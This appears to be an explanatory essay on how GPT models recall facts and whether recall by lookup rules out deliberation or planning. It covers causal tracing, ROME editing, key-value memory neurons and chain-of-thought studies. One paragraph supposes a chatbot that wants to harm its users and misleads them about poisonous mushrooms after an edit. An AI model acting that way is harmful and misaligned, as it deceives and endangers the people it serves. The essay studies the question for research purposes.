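# Factual recall in GPT models as lookup, and what it showed about deliberation

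## How a transformer produces a fact

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Nearly all such models use the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017, and OpenAI's GPT series is the best-known family of them. During training, a program runs the network over enormous amounts of text and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the piece that actually came next. Although nobody enters facts by hand, a trained GPT model given "The Space Needle is in the city of" assigns most of the probability to "Seattle".

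Between 2020 and 2022, several groups of researchers studied how transformers produce facts. Their results suggested that the models contain something like a store of associations, which an experimenter could alter one entry at a time. This encouraged the view that language models retrieve but do not reason. Whether the results support that view depends a good deal on what happens between the prompt and the answer.

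### One prompt through the network

Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (Radford, Wu and colleagues, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*). The vocabulary is built by starting from single bytes and merging sequences that often occur together, so a common word gets its own token and a rarer one is split into pieces. The Space Needle prompt becomes nine tokens: The, Space, Need, le, is, in, the, city, of. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) ran this exact prompt on GPT-J, an openly published network of six billion parameters with nearly the same design as GPT-2, and got a probability of 0.923 for "Seattle". Both models are very small by the standards of 2026, but much of the early evidence comes from them because anyone could download them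 and examine their internals.

The network first replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers (1,600 of them in the largest GPT-2). From then on it carries one running vector for each token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this the residual stream and compare it to a communication channel. It does no processing itself; every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the update at each layer as a plain sum:

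h = previous h + attention output + feed-forward output

Here h is the residual stream at one position. The largest GPT-2 has 48 layers and GPT-J has 28. Each layer only adds to h, so whatever an early layer contributes stays available to all later layers unless one of them adds its negative.

Attention copies information from earlier positions to later ones. Each layer has several attention heads working in parallel. For every position, a head computes a score against that position and each one before it, and turns the scores into weights that add up to one. It then takes the weighted mix of the vectors at those positions, applies a learned linear transformation, and adds the result to the stream. Later positions get no weight. At "le", attention can draw on "The", "Space" and "Need" to assemble the tower's name, but it cannot draw on "is in the city of", because those words come afterwards.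 What the network computes about the Space Needle at that position therefore doesn't depend on the question.

The feed-forward layer, which many papers call an MLP (multilayer perceptron), processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one weight matrix, which typically yields four times as many numbers as went in. A nonlinearity follows, a simple function that in the plainest version keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. A second matrix brings the result back to the original width:

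feed-forward output = W₂ · f(W₁ · x)

In GPT-2, the MLP's input x already includes the output of attention in the same layer. GPT-J instead runs attention and the MLP in parallel on the previous layer's h, but the sum above stays the same.

If the residual stream has width d, each layer's two feed-forward matrices have d × 4d entries each, or 8d² in total. Attention uses four d × d matrices, or 4d². The feed-forward matrices therefore hold about two thirds of each layer's weights, as *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) pointed out before arguing that feed-forward layers can be read as memories. In the largest GPT-2, each layer has 20.5 million feed-forward weights and 10.2 million attention weights. Across 48 layers, about 983 million of the model's roughly 1.5 billion weights are feed-forward weights. The feed-forward layers therefore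 have most of the room to store facts, though this does not prove that they do.

After the last layer, the network uses only the vector at the final position, "of", to predict the next token. It multiplies this vector by a matrix to get one score for each vocabulary entry. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. "Seattle" gets a probability of 0.923, and the roughly fifty thousand other tokens share the remaining less than 8%. This whole computation is one forward pass. To produce more text, the program appends the chosen token and runs the network again, so anything the model computes before the first word of its answer has to fit into a fixed number of layers.

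### How the answer reaches the last position

The equations don't explain how "Seattle" gets from the tower's name to the end of the sentence. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, using about 1,200 prompts each for GPT-2 and GPT-J, all of which the model completed correctly. In one part of the study, they took the running vector at the subject's last token, converted it into vocabulary scores as though it had already come out of the final layer, and looked at the fifty highest-scoring tokens. For "Iron Man" in GPT-2, these included Marvel, Ultron, Tony and Stark.

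To measure this, they counted how many of the fifty tokens occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. In GPT-2, the share was 4.1% when they averaged the raw vectors of the subject's tokens, before any layer had run, and close to 50% in the upper layers. They then zeroed the output of attention or feed-forward layers, ten layers at a time, and concluded that the early feed-forward layers do most of this enrichment. So by the time the network has processed "le", the vector there probably carries a good deal of information about the Space Needle, including its city.

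Overlap with Wikipedia is a rough measure of knowledge, and reading a middle-layer vector with the final layer's matrix assumes that both layers represent information in the same way. The blocking experiment in the same study doesn't rely on either method. Information moves between positions only through attention, so the team cut the attention links from the last position to the subject, in windows of nine layers for GPT-2 and five for GPT-J. Cutting them in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Cutting the links to the rest of the prompt lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the effect at earlier layers. The last position therefore receives the relation first, and attention heads in the upper layers later extract the subject's attribute that fits it. The team saw this kind of extraction in roughly 70% of predictions. Often the heads' own weights contained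 the link from subject to attribute, so even on this account the feed-forward layers are not the only place facts are stored.

Other heads hardly respond to the subject. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) found heads that attend to the relation and raise the scores of many answers that fit it, which for this prompt would presumably be cities in general. These heads explain why wrong answers of the right kind appear near the top of a model's list. The paper treats the answer as a sum in which several components each raise the scores of some candidates, and the correct candidate gets the highest total.

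### Language models as knowledge bases

Long before transformers existed, researchers had a standard format for facts called a fact triple, which consists of a subject, a relation and an object. One example is (Space Needle, is in the city of, Seattle). Meng and colleagues give the example (Megan Rapinoe, plays as a professional sport, soccer). A knowledge base is a database of such triples. Given a subject and a relation, it finds the matching entry and returns the object.

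Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, asked whether a language model could do the same job. They counted a model as knowing a triple if it correctly filled the gap in a sentence such as "Dante was born in ___". They built a test called LAMA from several collections of facts and gave it to models including BERT-large, a Google transformer with 340 million parameters trained to fill in blanked-out words. One comparison system extracted triples from sentences known to express the tested facts, with generous help in matching names. Another always answered with the most frequent objects for the relation. The figures are the percentage of facts for which the top answer was right.

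| Facts tested | BERT-large | Extraction system, with help | Most frequent object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google-RE (births and deaths) | 10.5 | 7.6 | 4.4 |
| T-REx (41 relations from Wikidata) | 32.3 | 33.8 | 22.0 |
| T-REx, one-to-one relations only | 74.5 | 10.0 | 1.8 |
| T-REx, many-to-many relations only | 24.3 | 36.7 | 22.0 |

BERT-large did strikingly well on one-to-one relations, such as a country and its capital, but when one subject had many objects, it barely beat a baseline that always gave the most common answer. Petroni and colleagues also warned that a high score need not mean the model understood the sentences in its training text, since it could have learned which names tend to occur together. Later tests gave some support to this warning. *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021), a review of this literature, describes experiments in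 which adding a negation or an irrelevant statement to the prompt sharply reduced BERT's accuracy.

GPT-2 did much worse on open questions. Radford and colleagues tested it on Natural Questions, a collection of real web queries, and it answered 4.1% correctly, though it was right 63.1% of the time on the one percent of questions where it was most confident. It gave "Charles Darwin" as the author of *The Origin of Species* with a probability of 83.4%. When asked for the largest US state by land mass, it named a state but the wrong one, giving "California" a probability of 59.2%.

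Larger models answer more factual questions correctly from memory. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) trained T5, a Google model in sizes from 220 million to 11 billion parameters, on questions and answers, then tested it with no documents to consult. On the quiz collection TriviaQA, the score rose from 29.1% for the smallest model to 50.1% for the largest. Extra training on sentences with the names and dates blanked out raised the largest model's score to 60.5%. Their best model scored slightly higher than systems that search for documents on another collection, WebQuestions (42.8% against 42.4%), but lower on Natural Questions (35.2% against 41.5%). These scores were, if anything, too low, since the team checked 150 supposedly wrong answers to Natural Questions by hand and found that only 62% were really wrong.

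So the facts had to be somewhere in the weights, but nobody knew where. Roberts and colleagues acknowledged that the model spread its knowledge over its parameters in a way they could not explain, that it generated plausible but made-up answers when its confidence was low, and that they could not correct or delete a particular fact. Within two years, other researchers were tracing single facts to particular layers and editing them there.

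Models have since become far better at this sort of test. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) asks short factual questions and allows no tools, because scores with tools are nearly perfect and show little about the weights. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro scored 72.1% on it, up from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Lookup, inference, deliberation and agency

Roberts and colleagues wrote that a model must "look up information" in its parameters, and the quotation marks are theirs. Their caution was sensible, because a model can produce a correct answer in quite different ways.

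Lookup means matching the input to a stored pattern and returning what is associated with it. Going directly from "Space Needle" and "city" to "Seattle" is lookup, even if the match takes many layers and the stored information is spread across millions of weights.

Multi-step inference means computing an intermediate result and using it to compute the answer. Given a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, a system may first compute Texas and then use it to get Austin. Alternatively, the same question may have appeared in its training data, and the system may return "Austin" by lookup. The answer is the same either way, so to tell the two apart, an experimenter has to look inside the network or test the system on combinations of facts that the training text is unlikely to contain.

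Deliberation is forming and comparing possible answers or actions before settling on one. For example, a system choosing a city for a conference might consider Seattle and Denver, weigh air fares against hotel prices, and reject Denver. The Dallas question involves no deliberation, since the system can reach Austin without considering an alternative. Deliberation can also extend over many forward passes, because a model can list and compare candidates in a chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering.

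Agency means having goals, choosing actions to achieve them, and changing course when circumstances require it. For example, an agent that has to get a speaker to Seattle by Friday books a flight, finds that the airline has cancelled it, and buys a train ticket instead. Deliberation can occur without agency. A route planner, for example, compares thousands of routes but does nothing if the driver ignores the result.

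A current model may need to reason to answer a question that looks like pure lookup. Dickson (2026), in *Frontier models can recover up to 65% of facts*, reported on a study by Google Research and the Technion in Israel. The study found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encode 95% to 98% of the facts tested but fail to recall a third without extra reasoning. With longer thinking, models recovered up to 65% of the facts they could not recall directly.

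Between 2019 and 2022, people who worried about advanced AI disagreed about what a next-token predictor was. Some saw it as a passive tool that completes text when someone runs it, and thought the danger lay mostly in what users did with the output. Others thought that a network trained to predict the writing of people who plan might come to contain something that plans, which could be dangerous in itself. Evidence that such a network found "Seattle" by lookup seemed to support the first view.

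## The argument from lookup to the absence of reasoning

Written out in full, the argument that a model like GPT contains no planner has three premises:

1. When a model recalls a fact, it does so by lookup.
2. Factual recall is typical of what the model does.
3. A system made of lookups neither deliberates nor pursues goals.

If all three hold, people who worried about plans forming inside a next-token predictor had the wrong kind of object in mind.

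Even if lookup is typical of a model's work, the model may still reason. If nine tenths of its work were recall, the remaining tenth could still be planning. The conclusion follows only if practically everything the model does is lookup, which no study of how it recalls facts about the Space Needle could show.

A system can deliberate even if every one of its steps is a lookup, but not if it does a single lookup per question and then stops. The control unit of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, is just a finite table. For each internal state and each symbol on the tape, the table gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. Run in a loop with enough tape, a suitable table can carry out any algorithm, including one that compares chess moves.

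### Approximate retrieval

The premise about recall comes from Meng and colleagues, who proposed that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network take in a representation of the subject and return memorized properties of it. They tested this with Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which writes one new fact into one feed-forward weight matrix. They drew no conclusions about reasoning or goals. On their project page, they distinguish knowing a fact from repeating words by rote, because knowledge carries over to new contexts, and they describe what they found in GPT as knowledge.

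Subbarao Kambhampati, who works on automated planning at Arizona State University, has defended something close to the premise that recall is typical. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), he describes language models as "n-gram models on steroids". An n-gram model predicts the next word from the n − 1 words before it, and by his estimate the model behind the original ChatGPT is roughly a 3,001-gram model. He argues that such models are good at "universal approximate retrieval". Unlike a database, which returns the exact record it holds, a language model rebuilds a likely completion word by word from mixed pieces of its training text, so it isn't guaranteed to reproduce even a text it has seen, and it can produce text that nobody has written before. Kambhampati compares this to System 1, Daniel Kahneman's name for fast, intuitive thinking, and sees nothing in the training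 that would produce principled reasoning.

His evidence comes from planning tests. In 2022 his group began giving GPT-3 problems from Blocks World, a standard exercise in which a program must find the moves that turn one arrangement of blocks into another. GPT-4 later solved about 30% of them. To test whether it was planning or retrieving, the group renamed the objects and actions. This leaves the logic of each problem unchanged and gives ordinary planning software no trouble, but GPT-4's score fell sharply. *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (Tayyar Madabushi, Torgbi and Bonial, 2025) reports that in one version of the test, people without special training solved 78% of the ordinary problems and GPT-4 solved 35.6%. With the names changed, GPT-4 solved none, or 2% if the prompt included a worked example.

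This is good evidence that GPT-4 relied heavily on familiar wording. But the group drew its conclusion from behavior alone, so the result has no particular connection to feed-forward layers. Kambhampati's retrieval is also much looser than lookup, because it can assemble a new text from many sources, whereas lookup returns what is stored. An argument that combines the ROME results with his planning tests therefore uses its key word in two different senses.

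### The current defense

GPT-4 is now an old model. Since 2024, developers have trained reasoning models to write a long chain of thought before they answer. These models have reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in May 2026 one from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics.

Kambhampati calls these "wondrous times" but still thinks retrieval explains most of what the models do. In *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, published in Quanta Magazine in July 2026, he places them "somewhere in the middle" between pattern matching and reasoning, though closer to pattern matching. He calls their written steps "mumblings", like the words a person mutters to jog their memory, where the exact words hardly matter. He suggests that the steps make a good answer more likely to come next, whether or not they describe a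 line of reasoning.

Several experiments support him on the written steps:

- In 2025 his group replaced a model's correct steps with wrong or irrelevant ones, and its performance on a formal reasoning task did not drop.
- The group also trained a model only on correct steps, and it still sometimes wrote invalid steps on the way to a correct solution.
- In 2024 researchers at New York University found that strings of dots could work in place of a readable chain of thought.
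- A 2025 study of openly available reasoning models found that 30% to 60% of their steps had almost no effect on the answer.

These results show that the written text can be a poor record of how a model got its answer, but not that the model retrieved the answer. If dots help, the extra forward passes must be doing something useful that the text doesn't show, which could be retrieval or inference. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, who has studied the shortcuts these models take, told Quanta Magazine that she considers three points established: chains of thought improve results, the text isn't necessarily faithful to what happens inside the model, and a lot of it is unnecessary.

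Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI rejects the skeptical reading. He says that a training quirk in now-obsolete models caused the earlier failures that Apple researchers reported, and that the model behind the unit distance result reasons as a human would. Kambhampati and Mitchell note that ordinary software often guides such systems and checks their output. Asked whether a proof checker had helped in this case, Bubeck pointed to the model's own chain of thought, although OpenAI has published only a rewritten summary of it.

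The unit distance result is hard to explain as retrieval, because the solution to an open problem can't have been in the training text. Kambhampati can reply that the model assembled it from many examples of what mathematical steps look like, and perhaps it did. But if retrieval can include combining known steps into a new and correct proof, it is no longer clear what reasoning would add, and calling the process retrieval doesn't show what the model is unable to do.

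### From extrapolation to the absence of agency

Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues come closest to stating the final step, from how a model works to its lack of agency. But they don't think language models merely look things up. They reject the label "stochastic parrot", which Emily Bender and colleagues introduced in 2021, with an example. Given "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =", a model answers 12, though the usual continuation of "8 + 3 =" is surely 11. It has picked up the rule "add, then add one more" from two examples. In their view, the prompt selects relevant patterns from the training data and the model extends them, which they call context-directed extrapolation.

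The paper's argument about agency starts with base models, which are trained only to predict text. A base model goes beyond the most likely continuation only when the prompt contains examples. The user's examples therefore limit what the model does, and the paper concludes that it will never gain agency in this setting. For models further trained to follow instructions, the paper cites a set of 1,000 experiments. The tasks these models could do without examples overlapped significantly with those models could do from examples, which suggests a common mechanism. The paper treats reasoning models as a better-guided form of the same thing.

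This shows at most where the task comes from. An agent told to get a speaker to Seattle pursues that goal even though someone else set it, and a language model that never sets its own goals could do the same. The paper's closing section also says that its account doesn't cover future methods or agentic AI, where a model takes many actions in a row, and that future AI may still pose a threat. Quanta Magazine reports that agentic systems have transformed software engineering since the fall of 2025, so the exception now covers much of what people use these models for.

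### What alignment writers took from ROME

Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, would be expected to argue from ROME to the absence of a planner if anyone did. The foundation Open Philanthropy had supported the work with an AI alignment grant. *But is it really in Rome?* (Thibodeau, 2022) ranked the ROME paper among the most influential for researchers who hope to align systems built with present methods.

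Thibodeau, however, was interested in ROME for nearly the opposite reason. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, had proposed finding a model's internal process for searching for plans and changing what that process searches for. Thibodeau hoped that a much better successor to ROME might make this possible, which assumes that a model could contain such a process. His own tests of edited facts disappointed him, and he warned that readers could infer too much from the paper.

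*How model editing could help with the alignment problem*, a 2023 post, also distinguishes facts from goals. It describes a hypothetical chatbot whose developers have edited out everything it knew about poisonous mushrooms. If the chatbot wanted to harm its users before the edit, it would still want to afterward. It could exaggerate the health benefits of wild mushrooms and dismiss the dangers, or relearn the missing facts from a document a user pasted in. The post therefore calls for methods that edit goals, and for tests on models that act in an environment.

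*Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (Beren, 2022) comes closest to arguing that a system made of lookups can't be an agent, though it doesn't rely on ROME. The essay distinguishes two ways of getting good answers. A direct optimizer works out its response on the spot, as a chess program does when it explores a tree of possible moves. An amortized optimizer learns a mapping from situations to answers during training and then applies it. Almost all modern machine learning, including language models, is amortized. Beren expected amortized systems to be safer overall because their behavior tends to stay close to their training data, while a direct optimizer with enough computing power can do something entirely new.

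That claim is more careful than the third premise, and Beren qualified it further. He said training could in principle produce a direct optimizer inside the learned mapping if that were the best way to get the answers right. He thought the fixed number of layers made a powerful optimizer unlikely within a single forward pass, but he accepted that one could form across many linked passes.

NicholasKees and janus (2022), in *Searching for Search*, gave related reasons for doubt. Recalling a memorized answer takes less computation than running a search. A transformer also can't send information back to an earlier layer, so it has to learn a subroutine twice, in different places, to use it twice in one pass. They suggested that transformers might be "just using a giant bag of heuristics", but left the question open.

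None of these writers argued from ROME to the absence of deliberation or goals. The full argument seems to have been mostly an impression. Readers learned that changing one matrix could make GPT place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and came away picturing the model as an enormous table. *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding*, a Communications of the ACM news feature written after OpenAI had introduced its first reasoning model, still raised the question of whether language models do more than implement "huge lookup tables".

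### Why recall says little about planning

Some problems with the argument are clear without new experiments. The first is that Meng and colleagues selected their prompts for recall. They had GPT-2 complete sentence templates about known facts and kept the cases where it named the correct object before any other capitalized word. They used 1,000 of these prompts for causal tracing, their method of damaging the input and restoring one internal state at a time to see which states bring the answer back. Every prompt therefore had a short factual answer that the model could already give.

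That is a sensible way to study recall, but it can't show how much of a model's work is recall. Similarly, quizzing a chess grandmaster only on the dates of past world championships would test the grandmaster's memory but not their chess. Thibodeau noted that the tracing picks out less decisive layers when the next word isn't a fact. Meng and colleagues wrote that they had not investigated "logical, spatial, or numerical knowledge". ROME therefore gave no support to the premise that recall is typical.

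A system that plans also needs memory. Kambhampati divides planning into two parts: knowing the available actions and their effects, and assembling them into a plan that works even when the steps interfere with one another. Finding that knowledge in a system doesn't show whether it can assemble a plan. Beren mentions AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which searches through possible moves but uses learned networks to suggest which moves to try and to estimate how good the resulting positions are. Someone who examined only those networks would find a quick mapping from positions to moves and could easily conclude that the program doesn't look ahead.

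Human experts such as chess masters also rely on memory, and people still accept that they plan. Chess masters remember positions from real games better than novices do because they store familiar groups of pieces as single units. *Searching for Search* notes that this advantage disappears when the pieces are placed at random.

ROME and causal tracing deal with single forward passes, but a model that writes ten thousand tokens of reasoning runs ten thousand passes, and each can draw on everything written so far. The text serves as the tape in the Turing machine example. This weakens the best structural argument against planning in transformers, because the limit on successive steps applies to one pass and not to the whole generation loop. Mor Geva told Communications of the ACM that bigger models tend to use the first half of their layers to extract a single fact, however many layers they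 have, and a written chain of thought gives them more time. An experiment on "The Space Needle is in the city of" can't show whether a trained model uses the loop to compare alternatives.

Finally, Meng and colleagues weren't looking for a planner, so their not finding one means little. How much a null result should change anyone's mind depends on this ratio:

P(no planner found | planner present) / P(no planner found | no planner present)

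If a method would miss a planner anyway, both probabilities are close to 1, and so is their ratio, so the odds hardly change. Even a deliberate search can run into this problem. NicholasKees and janus imagine researchers who suspect that a network proposes candidate solutions. The researchers look for these candidates with a simple probe, a small program trained to read information from the network's internal states. If the probe finds nothing, the candidates may still be there in a form it can't read. Or the network may search over constraints, much as a traveler knows that a distant trip will need a flight before deciding anything else. *Searching for Searching for Search*, a post from 2024, concluded that the whole project was so conceptually fraught that it might not be worth pursuing, which is as discouraging for anyone hoping to rule out a planner as for anyone hoping to find one.

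### The burden of proof

Defenders of the lookup picture can fairly reply that these objections allow for deliberation inside a language model but give no evidence of it. One can always say that a hidden planner is in a format no probe can read, but a claim that survives every failed search isn't worth much. On this view, known mechanisms should come first, and Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues accordingly propose that extrapolation and learning from examples in the prompt explain what models do until contrary evidence appears. Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that "a fake theory is worse than admitting that we don't have a theory".

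The article also cites the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who complained in 1976 that researchers gave parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND and GOAL and then assumed the parts did what the names described. He suggested calling the main loop G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone would still believe it understood anything. The same complaint could be made about the terms "reasoning model" and "chain of thought".

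This is the right attitude toward a claim that GPT-2 was secretly planning, but it only supports suspending judgment. The three-premise argument concludes that there is no planner, and that conclusion needs its own evidence. "Retrieval" can also be a misleading name.

Lookup is also not always the simpler mechanism. *Searching for Search* compares a book of memorized chess openings with a program that searches for good moves. The program could be much shorter than the book, though it takes more computation to run. Training has to fit the model's abilities into a limited number of weights and layers, and which limit matters more depends on the task. Storing the answer works best for a fact like the location of the Space Needle, but a model can't have stored the answer for a chess position that has never occurred before.

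### Evidence that would bear on each premise

An experimenter can test whether recall is lookup by changing a stored fact and asking the model about its consequences. If the model stores the Eiffel Tower's location in one entry and uses that entry whenever the location matters, changing it to Rome should also change the model's answers about how to get to the tower and which restaurants are nearby. If only some of those answers change, the model may store the fact in several places, or recall may be a messier process than lookup. The lookup account would also gain support if edits worked best in the layers where tracing locates the fact.

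Testing whether recall is typical of what models do requires tasks whose answers can't be in the training text. Charles Jin, a doctoral student at MIT, trained a language model on short programs for steering a simulated robot, as Communications of the ACM reports. About three quarters of the way through training, the model was writing correct programs for more than 90% of prompts. Jin then trained a probe to read facts such as the robot's direction from the model's internal state. Because a probe can learn to work out the answer by itself, he altered the meaning of the programming language to see whether the probe would adapt. It didn't, which suggests that the language model was keeping track of the robot. Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a model on New York taxi journeys. It gave usable routes, but the street map they reconstructed from its internal state contained flyovers and connections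 that don't exist, and it gave impossible routes when the prompt included closures. Both models were trained for a single task, and the results suggest a mixture of real computation and rough approximation.

Evidence of deliberation would have to show that competing answers or actions are present inside the model and affect its choice. If an experimenter suppressed the leading candidate and the model switched to a suitable alternative, that would be hard to explain as a single lookup. Later work on two-hop questions and on rhymes in poems used roughly this kind of intervention. A test for goals has to cover the whole loop of actions. An experimenter could put an agent in a situation unlike anything in its training, block its usual route to a result, and see whether it finds another way to the same result or just repeats the familiar steps.

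## What individual neurons store

In their December 2020 paper on key-value memories, Geva and colleagues pointed out that a feed-forward layer has almost the same equation as an older device called a neural memory. They then examined what a trained model stores in its feed-forward layers by studying individual neurons, each of which is one of the numbers between a layer's two weight matrices.

### A layer written as a memory

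In their notation, the layer takes a vector x and computes

FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

K and V are the layer's two weight matrices. Each has one row per neuron, so every neuron has a key (its row of K) and a value (its row of V). The layer takes the dot product of x with each key, which is large when the two vectors point in a similar direction. The nonlinearity f, here the plain version, turns negative results into zero. What remains is the neuron's coefficient, and the output is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its coefficient:

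FF(x) = f(x · k₁) v₁ + f(x · k₂) v₂ + f(x · k₃) v₃ + …

The neural memory that Sukhbaatar, Weston and Fergus proposed in 2015 computes

MN(x) = softmax(x · Kᵀ) · V

The only difference is the function in the middle. Softmax makes the coefficients add up to one, so a strong match lowers the coefficients of the others. In a feed-forward layer the coefficients have no fixed sum, so many neurons can be strongly active at once.

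In *Augmenting Self-attention with Persistent Memory* (2019), Sukhbaatar, Grave and colleagues replaced a transformer's feed-forward layers with a fixed set of learned key-value pairs in its attention layers, and the model performed as well as before. As Geva and colleagues noted, this doesn't reveal much about what the feed-forward layers of an ordinary transformer do.

Writing a feed-forward layer as keys and values doesn't show that it stores facts. Every network with two weight matrices and a nonlinearity between them has this form, including networks that calculate. For example, two neurons with keys 1 and −1, both with the value 1, output f(x) + f(−x). If f is ReLU, this is the absolute value of x for any number x. One can call this pair a memory with two entries, but it calculates the absolute value without storing any answers. Whether a real feed-forward layer works as a store depends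 on what its keys respond to and what its values contribute to the output.

### What the keys respond to

The team used a 16-layer language model with 247 million parameters, trained on WikiText-103, which contains over 100 million tokens from Wikipedia. Each layer has 4,096 neurons, each with one key, for a total of 65,536 keys. They picked ten keys at random from each layer, 160 in all. They ran every sentence in the training set through the model, stopping after the first word, the second word and so on. For each key, they kept the 25 sentence openings that gave its neuron the highest coefficients.

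Graduate students in language processing then read the 25 openings for each key. They described any pattern that occurred in at least three openings and classified it as shallow, such as a repeated word, or semantic, such as a common topic. They found at least one pattern for every key and an average of 3.6 per key. The patterns covered 65% to 80% of the openings.

A key in layer 1 responded to text ending in "substitutes". One in layer 6 responded to text about the military that ended in "base" or "bases". A key in layer 13 responded to unfinished time ranges, such as "between 3 pm and 7", and one in layer 16 responded to passages about television shows that had no particular words in common. Shallow patterns dominated layers 1 to 9, and semantic patterns dominated layers 10 to 16. The team checked this on 1,600 further keys by deleting single words from the text each key responded to. Deleting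 the last word changed the key's coefficient more than deleting the first, but deleting the last word had less effect in the upper layers.

The keys respond to patterns in text, a much broader category than facts. One key in layer 5 responded to the word "press", both where players press a button and where somebody talks to the press. A pattern had to appear in only three of 25 openings to count, which is a fairly low bar. Only one student judged each key, and the students saw only the strongest triggers, so they couldn't tell what else might activate the neuron.

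### What the values predict

To read a neuron's value, the team treated it as if it were the network's final vector and converted it into a ranking of the vocabulary. If the neuron stores something like "after this pattern comes this word", the top-ranked word should be the one that came next in the text that most strongly activates its key.

In layers 1 to 10, the two words almost never agreed. From layer 11 on, the share of neurons for which they agreed rose, but only to 3.5%. That is nearly nine thousand times the 0.0004% expected from random guessing, given this model's vocabulary of about 270,000 words. The lower layers may do worse partly because the final layer's matrix can't decode their format.

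Agreement was higher among the values that put the most probability on a single word. Of the 100 most confident values, 97 were in layers 11 to 16. For 46 of the 100, at least one of the key's top fifty triggers continued with the predicted word. The best examples complete stock phrases. One value predicts "part", as in "owing in large part", which was correct for 92% of its key's top triggers. Another predicts "line", as in "ship of the line", which was correct for 84%. Neither is a fact about the world in the way that the location of the Space Needle is.

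### Hundreds of neurons at once

The paper that described feed-forward layers as "key-value memories" contains measurements that don't fit what the phrase suggests, which is that a query goes in and one record comes out. People who repeated the phrase usually left those measurements out.

The team ran 4,000 sentence openings from outside the training set through the model. A typical opening activated 10% to 50% of the neurons in a layer (roughly 400 to 2,000). In every layer, for at least 68% of the openings, the word that the combined output ranked first was not the top word of any single value in that layer.

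A small example with invented scores shows how this can happen with only two active neurons:

| | Seattle | Tacoma | Portland |
|---|---|---|---|
| First value | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Second value | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Sum | 3 | 4 | 3 |

The first value favors Seattle and the second favors Portland, but the layer's output favors Tacoma.

When a neuron's prediction did match its layer's, the case was usually an easy one. In 60% of these cases the predicted word was a very common one such as "the" or "of", and in 43% the preceding text had fewer than five tokens. Geva and colleagues suggested that single neurons may "cache" very common patterns. These cases are the closest thing in their results to entries in a lookup table, and they mostly involve function words.

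Layers combine in much the same way. For about a third of the predictions, the model's final answer was already the top candidate in the residual stream within the bottom few layers. When adding a feed-forward layer's output to the stream changed the top candidate, the new one was rarely the layer's own top word. It was usually a word that neither the stream nor the layer had ranked first. The team examined 100 such changes in the last layer by hand. In 66 the new word was unrelated to the old one, as when "people" became "same", and in 34 it was related, as when "later" became "earlier".

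So a feed-forward layer usually works more like a weighted vote than like retrieving a record. The votes may well come from stored patterns, but the result can be something none of those patterns contains. The network as a whole may still recall "Seattle" by lookup, but the behavior of a single layer isn't enough to establish that.

### Values as concepts

Mor Geva later returned to the values with new co-authors. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, asked which group of words each value favors, instead of checking only its top word. Adding a value to the residual stream adds something to the score of every word in the vocabulary. Because softmax exponentiates the scores, the addition turns into a multiplication:

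new probability of w ∝ old probability of w × exp(m · (e_w · v))

Here v is the neuron's value, m is its coefficient for the current input, and e_w is the output vector for the word w. The product e_w · v is fixed once training ends, so each value ranks words in a fixed order, and the input only determines how strongly that ranking affects the output. If the whole exponent is 2 for "coffee" and 0 for "Seattle", the neuron multiplies the probability of "coffee" relative to "Seattle" by about 7.4.

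Graduate students examined the top thirty words for each of 160 value vectors from the Wikipedia model and 120 from the smallest GPT-2, looking for concepts that at least four of the words shared. This time, as a control, they also judged random vectors with the same mean and spread as the real ones.

| Share of top words that fit a concept | Wikipedia model | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Real values | 55.1% | 37% |
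| Random vectors | 22.7% | 16% |
| Output of a whole layer, not counting function words and punctuation | 19.7% | 11.8% |

One GPT-2 value favored the words "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers", "bar" and "sushi". Another favored words for quantities, such as "kg", "percent", "yards" and "pounds". Random vectors were a necessary control because people find some pattern in almost any list of thirty words, but the real values did more than twice as well as the random ones. The combined output of a layer was much harder to read than its parts, which fits the earlier finding that the parts add up to something different.

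Geva and colleagues also revised a conjecture from the 2020 paper, that a feed-forward layer might veto the leading candidate. They examined the ten most influential neurons in each layer and found that a word usually lost first place because other words overtook it. In a 24-layer GPT-2, these neurons gave an average score of 1.3 to words that rose to the top and stayed there, and 0.1 to words that fell from the top, so they had hardly pushed the falling words down. The exception was the last few layers, where some scores were strongly negative.

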